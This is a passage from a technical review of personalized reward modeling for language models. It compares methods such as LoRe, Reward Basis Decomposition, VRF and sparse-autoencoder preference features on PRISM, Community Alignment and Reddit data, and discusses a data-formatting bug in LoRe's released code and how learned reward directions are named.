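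The simulated users are also unrealistically consistent. Apart from those played by GPT-4o, they always pick the response with the higher reward. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that real participants repeated their choices 68% of the time. If every choice were equally likely to be a slip, that would imply slips in 20% of choices. With that many slips, estimating a user's weights with the same precision would take roughly three times as many comparisons, so the ten that suffice in a simulation might become about thirty.

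One experiment by Barreto and colleagues is less circular because the test user is not guaranteed to be a weighted sum of the learned functions. They treated eight existing reward models as users, trained on the choices of seven, and adapted to the eighth with 50 comparisons. They kept only pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, and repeated the test with the ten reward models in PersonalLLM. In most cases the shared basis matched or significantly beat both a single reward model and one with a refitted last layer. The advantage was less uniform than with the 13 features, as we would expect when the users are not constructed to fit the model.

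According to *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), benchmarks built on simulated users may overestimate what personalization systems can do. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated users most directly in *PRISM-X*. They brought back 530 of PRISM's original participants to compare four language models, and had GPT-4o play each of them in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in much the same order overall as the real ones. But on individual judgements they agreed with the real participants far less than those participants agreed with themselves, and they were much more alike than real people. Shenfeld and colleagues used the same kind of simulation, GPT-4o with PRISM profiles, to choose their six reward functions. The simulation is least accurate on individual judgements, which few-shot adaptation depends on.

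Barreto and colleagues expect their method to have a larger advantage with real people than with reward models, because each reward model has averaged away many individual differences. People may differ more than reward models do, but their choices are also noisier, which makes those differences harder to learn from a few comparisons.

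## Predicting the choices of real annotators

Shared reward bases have worked much less well with real annotators than with simulated users. A formatting bug in the code affected the largest published gain, LoRe's on PRISM, and later experiments on the same data found improvements of two percentage points or less. In the most thorough test, a well-fitted shared reward predicted people's choices better than an existing reward model did, but adding personal weights did not improve the predictions further. Annotators do differ in lasting ways, but the clearest difference found so far concerns bullet points, and knowing about it improves predictions only slightly.

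### LoRe's results in 2025

Bose and colleagues tested LoRe on two datasets of human choices. The first contains comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, with an identifier for each worker. They kept the 40 workers with at least 50 comparisons, fitted the basis on 20 of them, and treated the other 20 as new users with 50 comparisons each. They split the second dataset, PRISM, into 643 training participants and 643 new ones. Participants in both groups averaged fewer than four comparisons each.

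The table gives accuracy in percent. Except in the last row, the figures average over training users and new users.

| Test | Existing reward model | One shared reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 100 pairs per training worker | 56.8 | 60.0 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 65.6 |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per training worker | 56.8 | 63.7 | 63.1 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| PRISM | 58.0 | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.9 | 71.0 |
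| PRISM, new participants only | 57.3 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

On Reddit, LoRe's lead over the shared reward falls from 5.6 points to 2.8 when each training worker supplies 150 pairs instead of 100. If the lead came entirely from knowing the workers' tastes, we would expect extra choices from each worker to help LoRe at least as much as the shared reward. The lead may have shrunk because the shared reward was still improving quickly at 100 pairs per worker. At that level, 20 workers provide only 2,000 pairs, which is very few for fitting a head with 4,096 weights.

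The PRISM result is more surprising, because LoRe gained 10 points on new participants with fewer than four comparisons each, whereas the gain for new Reddit workers was 6.2 points with 50 comparisons each. In Barreto and colleagues' simulation, fewer than ten comparisons gave no improvement over a single reward, even though the simulated raters never made mistakes. PRISM's participants may well be more varied than the Reddit workers, but we should look for another explanation when so little information produces such a large gain.

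### A formatting fault in the released code

In 2026, Eldagla and colleagues reported a fault in LoRe's released code. It stored each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a Python list. When the code converted the conversation into the model's input format, the rejected response appeared inside square brackets and quotation marks. A reward model could therefore identify the chosen response by checking for brackets, without using the quality of the responses or the user's taste. The held-out pairs had the same fault, so testing on them did not expose it.

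The fault also made every column of the basis converge on the direction that detects the brackets, because the brackets predict choices far better than any preference does. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, LoRe's accuracy on PRISM fell from about 0.98 to about 0.59, the same as the existing reward model's.

They also corrected a second error. The code was meant to extract the existing model's reward head, which LoRe can use as an anchor for its columns, but it took a column from a weight matrix inside the last layer instead. This changed what the anchor meant and which baseline LoRe was compared with, but it could not have leaked the answers.

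The faulty code scored 98%, while the published score is 71.0%, and nobody has shown how the fault affected the published table. A single direction is enough to detect brackets, so a shared reward trained on the same faulty inputs should also have scored about 98%, but the published shared reward scored 62.5%. The published runs may have used a different version of the code or data. Eldagla and colleagues say that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the fault did affect the published numbers. Bose and colleagues do not appear to have issued a public correction.

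Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Lee and colleagues behind HyRe, reran the Reddit experiment, which Eldagla and colleagues did not. They used LoRe as a baseline for a new method in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. On Reddit, LoRe beat a shared reward by 1.8 points with 100 pairs per training worker and by 0.8 points with 150. On PRISM, it scored 60.0%, against 60.1% for the shared reward. These runs are not an exact replication because they fine-tuned a small language model, whereas Bose and colleagues used fixed embeddings from a much larger reward model. They still suggest that LoRe has a real but small advantage on Reddit and none on PRISM.

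### Personal weights on Community Alignment and PRISM

Eldagla and colleagues then asked whether Reward Basis Decomposition, which separates the population direction from each user's deviation, would do better on corrected data. Their main experiment used 200 Community Alignment annotators who wrote in English, with a median of 225 pairs each. They split the data by conversation turn, so no turn appeared in both the training and test sets.

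The existing reward model predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. Reward Basis Decomposition improved on this by 3.0 points, and using twenty columns instead of one made little difference. LoRe predicted only 61%, 3.2 points below the existing model, although it fitted 99.5% of its training pairs, so it had mostly memorized the training data.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRe. Eldagla and colleagues turned off its anchor, which they called the most favourable setting because a strong anchor pulls the basis towards the existing reward head. But that head was more accurate than LoRe here, so a strong enough anchor would have raised LoRe's accuracy to nearly the same level. They also tuned their own method's penalties over 33 runs.

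To find out where the 3.0 points came from, they set every user's deviation to zero and predicted everyone's choices from the population direction alone. Accuracy hardly changed, with the deviations contributing −0.0007 ± 0.0019 (the uncertainty is the spread between training runs). With a single column, a deviation can change a user's predictions only by reversing them, which happened in 13 of 1,000 fits.

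A heavy penalty could have produced this result by forcing the deviations towards zero, so Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths, including zero, and found no benefit at any of them. They also found no benefit when they looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250. This second check is limited because 250 pairs is only slightly more than the median of 225, and a benefit might still appear with a thousand choices per person.

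Few-shot adaptation gave the same result. The researchers fitted the basis and the population direction on 140 of the users, then estimated deviations for the other 60 from 5 to 50 pairs each. Without adaptation, the population direction predicted 66.6% of the new users' choices, 2.9 percentage points more than the existing reward model.

| Pairs from each new user | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
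| Accuracy after adaptation | 65.4% | 65.5% | 66.3% | 66.1% |
| Change from adapting, in points | −1.2 ± 1.3 | −1.1 ± 1.0 | −0.3 ± 0.4 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With five or ten pairs, the deviations mostly fit noise. A developer using this method would have predicted these users' choices better by ignoring their individual comparisons.

On PRISM, where the median user had 15 held-out pairs, a direction fitted to one participant predicted a second participant's choices about as well as the second participant's own direction did. In a control, Eldagla and colleagues had planted strong preferences and found them with fifteen comparisons per person, but they accept that real preferences may be weaker or take a form that their model can't represent. All the fits use embeddings from one reward model and assume that each person's reward is linear in those embeddings.

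### The importance of the shared baseline

In the same paper, Eldagla and colleagues compared several ways of choosing a single direction for everybody. The result affects how we should read almost every claim of successful personalization.

| Direction used for all users | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward head | 59.0% | 63.6% |
| Mean embedding difference | 59.1% | 63.8% |
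| Logistic regression on the training pairs | 57.6% | 64.9% |
| Population direction from Reward Basis Decomposition | 63.3% | 70.5% |

The last two rows show the same kind of model fitted to the same choices, yet the results differ by more than five points on both datasets. The penalties and the stopping rule probably explain the gap, since a head with thousands of weights overfits easily. None of this difference involves individual taste, so a personalized method that beats a carelessly fitted shared reward by five points may just have a better shared component.

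These figures come from one split and a separate fit. On Community Alignment, the population direction's lead over the existing head is 6.9 points here but 3.0 in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain why. When Eldagla and colleagues shuffled winners and losers, the population direction's accuracy fell to chance, so that accuracy depends on people's choices.

The population direction also depends on the dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted only 59.8% of Community Alignment choices, worse than the existing reward head. PRISM and Community Alignment differ in their prompts and responses as well as their annotators, so the population direction partly captures the setting in which people made their choices. A shared reward fitted in one context may therefore need refitting in another, even if personal weights are unnecessary within each.

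### One personal weight that does help

Movva and colleagues had already reported in October 2025 that annotator-specific weights improve prediction on Community Alignment. Unlike a shared reward basis, their approach finds the features before measuring how much annotators disagree about each one. It represents the difference between two responses as 32 sparse features, each with a short description.

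For a feature j and an annotator a, their model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βⱼₐzⱼ + γℓ),

where zⱼ measures how much more of the feature A has than B, ℓ is the difference in word count, and α is a constant. The weights βⱼₐ vary between annotators around an average βⱼ, with standard deviation τⱼ. A large τⱼ means that annotators disagree about the feature.

The most divisive feature by far was writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with an average weight of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42. An annotator one standard deviation above the average, at 0.05, hardly cares about the format. For an annotator one standard deviation below it, at −0.79, each standard unit of extra prose cuts the odds of choosing a response by more than half. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. The next most divisive features had standard deviations of about 0.22,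 and the least divisive, whether a response avoids discussing food, had a standard deviation of 0.07.

These differences are unlikely to be noise. Movva and colleagues randomly split the annotators into two halves and estimated τⱼ separately in each. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77. The preference for paragraphs also varied with age, gender and education.

To test whether this disagreement helps with prediction, they fitted average weights on annotators with fewer than 100 annotations. They then used 1 to 16 conversations from each more active annotator to adjust only the weight on paragraphs, and predicted that annotator's remaining choices. After 16 conversations, the AUC was up to 1.1% higher than with the average weight, a small but statistically significant gain. When only a few conversations were used, choosing ones whose responses differed strongly in format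 worked better than choosing them at random.

Personalizing the weight on paragraphs improves prediction much less than a better shared model can. On Community Alignment, the 32 sparse features reached an AUC of 0.687, and a fine-tuned reward model that used no information about the annotators reached 0.769. Personalization closes only about an eighth of that gap. Movva and colleagues prefer the sparse features because a developer can personalize formatting without also personalizing politics, and they acknowledge that less interpretable methods might gain more. They did not adjust many features at once because most annotators had made too few choices.

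### Why one weight helped when many did not

The small size of the gain doesn't quite reconcile the two results, because Eldagla and colleagues should still have been able to see it. If the score gaps follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.011 in AUC from 0.687 corresponds to roughly 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, and the spread between their runs was only about 0.2 points. Their method apparently failed to detect a disagreement that a much simpler model detected.

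Part of the gain may come from the choice of baseline. Movva and colleagues fitted the average weights on less active annotators and tested them on more active ones. If active annotators dislike paragraphs more than less active ones do, each personal weight would partly correct the same error in the average. Except in their test with 60 new users, Eldagla and colleagues computed the population direction from the same users they compared it on, so it had no such error to correct. Refitting the average weights on the active annotators would show how much of the gain remains. Some probably would, because weights vary considerably between annotators.

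The number of things to estimate is a more important difference. Movva and colleagues adjust a single weight and already know roughly how much people vary on it. If an annotator makes 16 ordinary comparisons, each provides at most about 0.25 units of statistical information about the weight, for a total of 4. The prior for the paragraphs feature contributes 1/0.42², or about 5.7 units, so the estimate moves about 40% of the way from the average towards the value that best fits the annotator's own choices. For the food feature, the prior contributes about 204 units and the estimate moves only 2%. The method therefore adapts where people are known to differ and is largely unaffected by chance patterns elsewhere. Information grows with the square of the difference in format, so choosing strongly contrasting responses helps.

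Reward Basis Decomposition has no such guidance. It has to discover from 200 users which of 4,096 dimensions they disagree about, while also estimating up to 20 weights per user. Its penalty treats deviations of equal length the same, whether they concern formatting or something everybody agrees on. Removing the penalty did not help, but that also removes the protection against noise. In the control with planted preferences, knowing a user's own direction raised accuracy by about 30 points, whereas the preference about paragraphs is worth about one point. No experiment has established whether the method can find a disagreement that small.

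Another difference is that Movva and colleagues used a general text embedding, while Eldagla and colleagues used one from a reward model already trained on pooled choices. That training might make the embedding less sensitive to qualities people disagree about, because opposing preferences cancel when pooled. Running both methods on both embeddings, with the same 200 annotators, would distinguish between these explanations.

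### Treating user weights as uncertain

Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), addresses the problem of estimating weights from very few choices. LoRe and PReF give each user one set of weights, however many comparisons the user has made. VRF represents each user as a probability distribution, so the model can rely less on uncertain estimates of that user's tastes.

An encoder network turns each of the user's comparisons into a bell curve in a 64-dimensional space, with a mean μᵢ for the apparent taste and a variance σᵢ² for how unclear it is. In each dimension, VRF combines the curves by weighting the means by their precision:

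μ = (Σᵢ μᵢ/σᵢ²) / (Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²), σ² = 1 / (Σᵢ 1/σᵢ²).

Each shared reward function has a bell curve in the same space, and functions whose curves are closer to the user's get more weight. As in LoRe, the weights are non-negative and sum to one. A new user's weights come from a pass through the encoder and this matching step, without any fitting.

The variance σ² shrinks with every comparison, whether or not the comparisons agree. Two comparisons that each have variance 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, even if they point in opposite directions. So σ² mostly measures how much data there is. It can reflect inconsistency only if the encoder assigns a high variance to individual comparisons.

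Disagreement enters at the next step. Let m be the weighted average of the reward gaps that the shared functions give to a pair, and let s² be the weighted variance of those gaps. VRF predicts

P(A preferred to B) = σ(m / √(1 + πs²/8)),

where σ is again the logistic function. The more the functions disagree, the closer the prediction is to one half. During training this also reduces the influence of pairs on which they disagree strongly.

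Suppose the shared functions are Ana's and Ben's rewards, and Chloe weights them equally. If one response is 1 unit longer and 1 unit warmer than another, the reward gaps are 2 for Ana and 0 for Ben, so m = 1 and s² = 1. VRF predicts that Chloe chooses the longer, warmer response with probability 0.70, while her true probability is 0.73. The prediction is closer to 0.69, the probability for a user who is equally likely to have Ana's tastes or Ben's, because the formula treats Chloe's mixed tastes much as it would treat uncertainty about what her tastes are.

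Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter language model for all the methods they compared. In the PRISM test, the 623 new participants supplied an average of 9.6 comparisons each. The table gives percentages averaged over training users and new users.

| Test | One shared reward | VPL | PAL | LoRe | VRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 150 pairs per training worker | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 61.7 | 62.9 |
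| PRISM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 61.8 |

VRF scored highest on both datasets, but it beat a shared reward by only 2.0 points on Reddit and 1.7 on PRISM. Its Reddit score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five runs, so its lead over LoRe there is uncertain. On PersonalLLM's simulated users at α = 0.001, VRF scored 95.3%, 4.9 points above the shared reward.

It is also unclear whether the gains on real annotators come from information about individual users. Lee and colleagues do not report accuracy when every user receives the average weights, or when the encoder receives another user's comparisons. Either test would separate the gains due to personal information from those due to a better shared reward, as setting the deviations to zero did for Reward Basis Decomposition. When they replaced the new loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, accuracy on PRISM fell to 58.2%,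 below that of the single shared reward. The way the loss limits overfitting may therefore matter as much as the user weights. Using a lighter form of fine-tuning on the same model had a smaller effect, giving 60.9% accuracy.

Results with different amounts of data raise the same doubt. Among new PRISM participants, VRF's lead over PAL, its best competitor, was largest (1.9 points) when each participant had supplied only one comparison. One comparison gives little information about a person, so a good shared reward could explain the lead. Alternatively, PAL may overfit a single comparison because it fits its weights by gradient descent.

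VRF improved accuracy only modestly, but on PRISM its probabilities were more reliable than the shared reward's. The typical difference between the predicted probabilities and how often people chose that way fell from 8.4 percentage points to 2.7. The shared reward was so overconfident that its average log loss was 0.686, barely better than the 0.693 of a coin toss, and VRF reduced it to 0.635. But dividing all the shared reward's gaps by a suitable constant would also make it less confident, without using any information about users. On Reddit with 150 pairs per worker, VRF's log loss was 0.720, which is worse than a coin toss.

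### How much individual taste is left to find

Low accuracy leaves room for better personalization only if the remaining errors reflect stable tastes. On Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues' fine-tuned reward models predicted 68.6% of choices with 3 billion parameters and 68.7% with 8 billion, so the larger model hardly helped. If these annotators made mistakes in about 20% of their choices, as the repeated judgements in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would suggest, even a perfect model of each person's tastes would score about 80%.

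That would leave roughly 11 points for individual tastes and for shared preferences that the models have not learned. This estimate is very rough because the consistency rate comes from ten people judging different material. Having some of the Community Alignment annotators judge their earlier prompts again would give a better estimate.

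## Naming the recovered dimensions and checking the names

Only one personal weight improved predictions for real annotators, and it was for a named feature, writing in paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. A name helps developers judge whether a dimension is safe to personalize and gives users something to object to. But a language model can write a plausible name for almost any direction, so names need testing. Names for sparse features of response pairs pass such a test more than half the time, though often loosely, while names for principal components usually fail. Names for a whole fitted reward direction are the least reliable because they can change with the model that wrote the comparison texts.

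### Two ways to name a direction

Researchers usually name a direction by scoring many responses along it, showing a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and asking it what separates the two groups. Shenfeld and colleagues named PReF's dimensions this way using GPT-4, which labeled one of them informal versus formal.

Naming a direction from its highest- and lowest-scoring responses can mislead. Suppose a direction gives equal weight to length and warmth. The top responses are long and warm, the bottom ones are short and cold, and a model might reasonably call the direction "caring". But that name doesn't usefully describe a long, cold response or a short, warm one, which both score in the middle. Rotated axes would also fit the preference choices equally well, and a model would find a name for each rotated version. In PReF, GPT-4o wrote the responses to vary in formality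 and six other attributes, so the extremes of almost any axis would probably differ in at least one of them.

The alternative is to start from a named concept, such as confidence, and measure the cosine between its concept vector and the recovered direction. This gives a number instead of a description, but it can only find concepts that somebody listed in advance.

### What sparse autoencoders look for

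A sparse autoencoder searches for directions that should be easier to name in the first place. It turns an embedding x into a list of feature values f, keeps only the largest few, and tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

f = top(W(x − b)), x̂ = Df + b.

Here "top" sets all but the largest values to zero, and training adjusts W, D and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The columns need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the embedding has dimensions.

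Suppose half of the pairs in a dataset differ only in length and the other half only in warmth, by the same amount. The differences then vary equally in every direction, so principal component analysis cannot distinguish the length and warmth axes from the diagonals between them. An autoencoder limited to one feature per pair can reconstruct all the differences only if its two features are length and warmth. If every pair differed equally in both qualities, it would find "longer and warmer" and "longer and colder" instead. The method therefore depends on the assumption that the two responses in each pair differ in few ways. This resembles the assumption behind varimax, except that it concerns the responses.

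### From features to described preferences

Movva and colleagues apply this idea to the difference between the embeddings of two responses. They embed the responses with a general OpenAI model and leave out the prompt, because including it raised the average AUC by less than 0.01. They also let feature values be negative. If a feature tracks emoji, a positive value means that response A has more and a negative value means that B does. A standard autoencoder tended to learn a separate feature for each case.

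Their autoencoders have 32 features, of which four are active in a typical pair. Increasing the number to 128 lowered the share of features that were both distinct and well described from 39% to 29%, and it did not improve predictions. On Community Alignment, however, it raised the number of distinct features from 24 to 72. Using 32 features therefore gives a convenient level of detail, but it does not show how many ways responses differ.

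People's choices have not affected the features so far, and they barely affect principal components either. The features describe what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions for starting conversations about values, but PRISM's features mostly concern style, tone and whether the model answers at all, while Community Alignment's concern content, such as social justice or practical steps. This is probably because PRISM sampled from 21 models, while Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values.

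GPT-5 next writes a short description of each feature from five pairs in the top 5% of the feature's values, and repeats this with different pairs to produce five candidates. For each description, GPT-5-mini judges which response fits it better in 300 other pairs where the feature is active. The description's fidelity is the correlation between these judgements and the feature's values. Movva and colleagues keep the candidate with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

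They use the choices only after that, in the same kind of logistic regression as for individual annotators, but with one weight per feature shared by all annotators.

They ran the method on seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. Their headline averages match the averages for the five datasets for which they plot scores. The table gives the AUC for predicting choices in those five datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and the Reddit data come from the Stanford Human Preferences collection.

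| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Full embedding | Fine-tuned reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features achieve 67% of the reward model's gain over chance and 84% of the full embedding's gain. On HH-RLHF, most of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from the embedding, which achieves only about half of the reward model's gain.

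These percentages apply to the feature values, not to their descriptions. Predicting the choices from GPT-5-mini's judgements would measure how much the descriptions explain. The percentages would probably be lower, because the judgements match the feature values imperfectly.

### How well the descriptions fit

Movva and colleagues also used the same procedure to name two simpler sets of directions, the top 32 principal components and the 32 embedding coordinates that vary most. The table gives averages over all seven datasets.

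| Directions | Mean fidelity | Features with a significant description | Of these, distinct from one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.33 | 19.6 of 32 | 18.0 |
| Highest-variance coordinates | 0.20 | 12.7 of 32 | 10.7 |
| Principal components | 0.13 | 4.9 of 32 | 4.6 |

The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder. Its features are active in about one pair in eight, and it is tested only on those pairs. A principal component has some value for every pair, so its 300 test pairs include many where the two responses hardly differ along it and any judge would struggle. But single coordinates have the same disadvantage and still did much better than principal components. This suggests that the components of a Decomposed Reward Model may also be hard to read as human considerations, although they come from reward models rather than a general text embedding.

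Even for a sparse feature, a description can pass the test while accounting for little of the feature's variation. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, which means the description accounts for roughly 3% of the variation. At the mean fidelity of 0.33, it accounts for about 11%. Movva and colleagues recommend treating the descriptions as starting points and reading examples across a feature's whole range.

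Another check compared the features with explanations that some Community Alignment annotators had written for their preferences, which the method had not used. For 5,000 pairs, a language model judged whether the explanation mentioned any of the pair's four active features. The explanations did so in 60.4% of cases, against 33.3% for four inactive features. This is good evidence that the descriptions fit the pairs, but weaker evidence that they give people's reasons. An annotator who explains a choice will mention something in the responses, and the active features already describe what is in them. A stricter control would use active features that don't predict choices.

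Three outside machine-learning researchers rated 47 features that significantly predicted choices. By median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 were helpful. The researchers judged interpretability by whether the wording was clear and easy to apply, so a clear but wrong description would have been rated interpretable.

Movva and colleagues also compared their sparse features with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI, a method that prompts a language model to explain individual choices and then clusters the explanations. Across five datasets, 43 of the top 50 sparse features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles. The principles tended to be broader, and none captured LMArena voters' preference for headings and lists. But the principles' values came from a language model's judgments, while the sparse features apparently kept their original numerical values,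 which carry more information.

Judging by the matched examples in the paper, changing the random seed or the embedding model produced similar features on HH-RLHF, though some matches are loose. For example, one run's "does not provide concrete instructions" for a harmful or rude action is matched with another run's "responds briefly without providing specific, detailed information", but a developer concerned about safety would treat the two very differently.

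### The same feature in different datasets

The estimated preferences differ widely between datasets. The table gives the change in a response's predicted win rate, in percentage points, when it has the feature.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
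| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Community Alignment | Uses prose instead of lists | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

Each dataset has its own autoencoder, so these features are not directly comparable. Movva and colleagues therefore had GPT-5-mini apply the same 12 descriptions to 10,000 pairs from each dataset. A flippant joke in place of advice raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and LMArena and lowered it on HH-RLHF. An informal tone helped on LMArena but was the feature PRISM's participants disliked most. A critical stance helped on Reddit and hurt on Community Alignment. Mixing such datasets, as developers often do, can train a reward model on contradictory preferences.

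The preference for jokes in the Reddit data may not mean that Reddit users like jokes in general. The Reddit "choices" are differences in upvotes between comments, and someone amused by a joke on a forum may not want one from an assistant. The prompts also differ, and jokes in place of advice may suit the questions people ask on Reddit better than those in HH-RLHF, even for the same reader.

The sustainability feature shows how an accurate name can lead to a wrong conclusion about annotators. Three quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the 34-point drop. The examples suggest that annotators were probably rejecting irrelevant advice. In one, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and the losing response recommends renting clothes to help the environment. Features computed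 from responses alone can't represent relevance to the prompt, so a reward model could learn to penalize sustainability even when a user asks about it.

### Reward models built from sparse features

Other researchers put sparse features inside the reward model, so that each score is a sum of parts that might have names. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) do this with SARM, described in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. They train an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model as it reads 50 million web texts, then attach a linear reward head to the features and train on ordinary preference pairs. GPT-4o describes each feature from texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight covers calculations and programming, and another covers ethical considerations. The published settings for the 8-billion-parameter model give 65,536 features with 192 active at a time,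 so a complete explanation of one score would still be long. Preference training also changes the layers that feed the autoencoder but not the autoencoder itself, so features that were sparse and distinct on web text may become less so.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses autoencoders released by other groups and keeps the language model fixed. The method counts how often each feature is active in chosen and in rejected responses, and selects the 128 features that most favour each side. A small network then scores a response from its projections onto the directions of these 256 features. With about 1,000 training pairs, this beat most conventional reward models on truthfulness and safety data while training less than 1% as many parameters. Unlike principal components, the selected features depend on which responses were preferred. But each dataset concerns a single quality that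 the researchers already knew, so the experiments test efficient prediction more than the discovery of unknown considerations.

### Comparing a reward direction with concept vectors

While features are small parts of a preference, Eldagla and colleagues tried to name a whole preference, the population direction that Reward Basis Decomposition fits to 941 Community Alignment users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the contrasting texts for 11 concepts. The table gives the cosines for the seven concepts that stood out from random directions, along with those for the existing reward head.

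| Concept | Population direction | Existing reward head | Population direction without the head's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.077 | 0.252 | 0.070 |
| Helpfulness | 0.065 | 0.494 | 0.051 |
| Fluency | 0.062 | −0.042 | 0.063 |
| Diversity | 0.060 | 0.408 | 0.048 |
| Formatting | 0.053 | 0.362 | 0.043 |
| Repetition | −0.041 | −0.394 | −0.030 |
| Factuality | 0.035 | 0.457 | 0.023 |

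In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, with any given vector. The alignments of roughly 0.03 to 0.08 are two to five times that, so they are probably not due to chance. They are still small, since a cosine of 0.077 means that only 0.6% of the direction's squared length lies along the confidence vector.

The concept vectors also overlap, so these seven findings are not separate. The vectors for safety and values have a cosine of 0.98, and a standard measure of how many independent directions a set contains gives about 3.5 for the 11 concepts.

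In Eldagla and colleagues' results, removing the existing head's component from the population direction leaves between 79% and 102% of the alignment for the first five concepts in the table. This suggests that, contrary to their conclusion, the direction does not inherit most of its alignment from its small overlap with the head.

A more serious problem is that the concept vectors depend on which language model writes the texts. Eldagla and colleagues gave two models identical prompts for six concepts and compared the resulting vectors.

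| Concept | Cosine between the two models' vectors |
|---|---|
| Creativity | 0.95 |
| Formatting | 0.93 |
| Diversity | 0.83 |
| Fluency | 0.78 |
| Confidence | 0.76 |
| Repetition | −0.25 |

The average cosine between the two models' vectors is 0.67. Splitting one model's texts in half and computing a vector from each half gave cosines between 0.85 and 0.99, so too few texts can't explain the disagreement. For repetition, the two models' vectors are close to perpendicular, with a negative cosine, although both models' texts looked correct on inspection. A concept vector averages every difference between the high and low texts, so if one model's repetitive texts were also longer and the other's were also shorter, for example, that could be enough to reverse the sign.

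If two versions of a concept have a cosine of 0.67 with each other, a direction with a cosine of 0.08 to one could have any cosine from −0.69 to 0.80 with the other. The actual change was smaller. With the second model's vectors, the population direction's alignments kept their order, but its alignment with diversity was no longer distinguishable from chance. Eldagla and colleagues recommend reporting which model wrote the texts, or averaging over several models.

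### Naming the scores instead of the vector

The population direction is also hard to determine as a vector. Different random starting points lead to almost the same vector once training has finished (cosine 0.9999), but stopping after 1,500 steps instead of 10,000 gives cosines from 0.68 to 0.97, which could easily be mistaken for several distinct solutions. Different training splits of the same users give a cosine of 0.86. The directions fitted to separate halves of the users agree much less as vectors (0.37) than in their scores (0.92).

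The same pattern appears when Eldagla and colleagues compare the population direction with the existing reward head. On Community Alignment, the two vectors have a cosine of 0.05, but their scores correlate at 0.75. On PRISM, the figures are 0.01 and 0.63. The discrepancy remains with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. The lists of the 50 features most aligned with each vector have only two features in common on Community Alignment and one on PRISM. Anyone naming the vectors from these lists would describe two unrelated sets of values, even though the vectors rank responses in broadly similar ways.

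For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers, warmth and a quirk of the embedding model, with standard deviations across responses of 1 and 0.05. Reward heads (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8 because they weight the quirk in opposite directions, but their scores correlate at 0.96 because the quirk hardly varies. The concept vector for warmth, (1, 0), has a cosine of only 0.32 with either head. Its scores correlate with theirs at 0.99, so both heads should be named "warmth" despite the low cosine.

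So a name should describe how a direction scores responses. For a direction v and a concept vector c, the relevant number is the correlation between their scores on real pairs,

vᵀΣc / √(vᵀΣv · cᵀΣc),

where Σ is the covariance of the embedding differences. Eldagla and colleagues report score correlations between fitted directions, but they give the concept alignments only as cosines. The low cosines therefore leave open how much of the population's preference the named concepts explain.

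Score correlations can also mislead because they depend on the responses in the dataset. If longer responses also tend to be warmer, a direction that rewards only length will correlate with warmth. Pairs of responses that differ in one quality but match on the other would show which one the direction rewards.

### Experts named by the prompts they handle

Wang and colleagues, whose sparse mixture of reward heads adapted to new attributes better than MiCRo, give each head a different kind of name, based on the 20 prompts that the router sends to it most strongly. The names from their preference-700K model include "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem" and "asks for personal advice or recommendations".

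These groupings are fairly coherent. On Reddit data, 85% of the prompts that most strongly activated an expert came from that expert's main category (academic, professional, cooking or fiction), although the model received no information about subject areas. The figure was 61% for an ordinary mixture and 50% for MiCRo. On preference-700K, each expert was on average 15 percentage points more accurate on its own prompts than the experts as a group, while the advantage was close to zero in the ordinary mixture and MiCRo.

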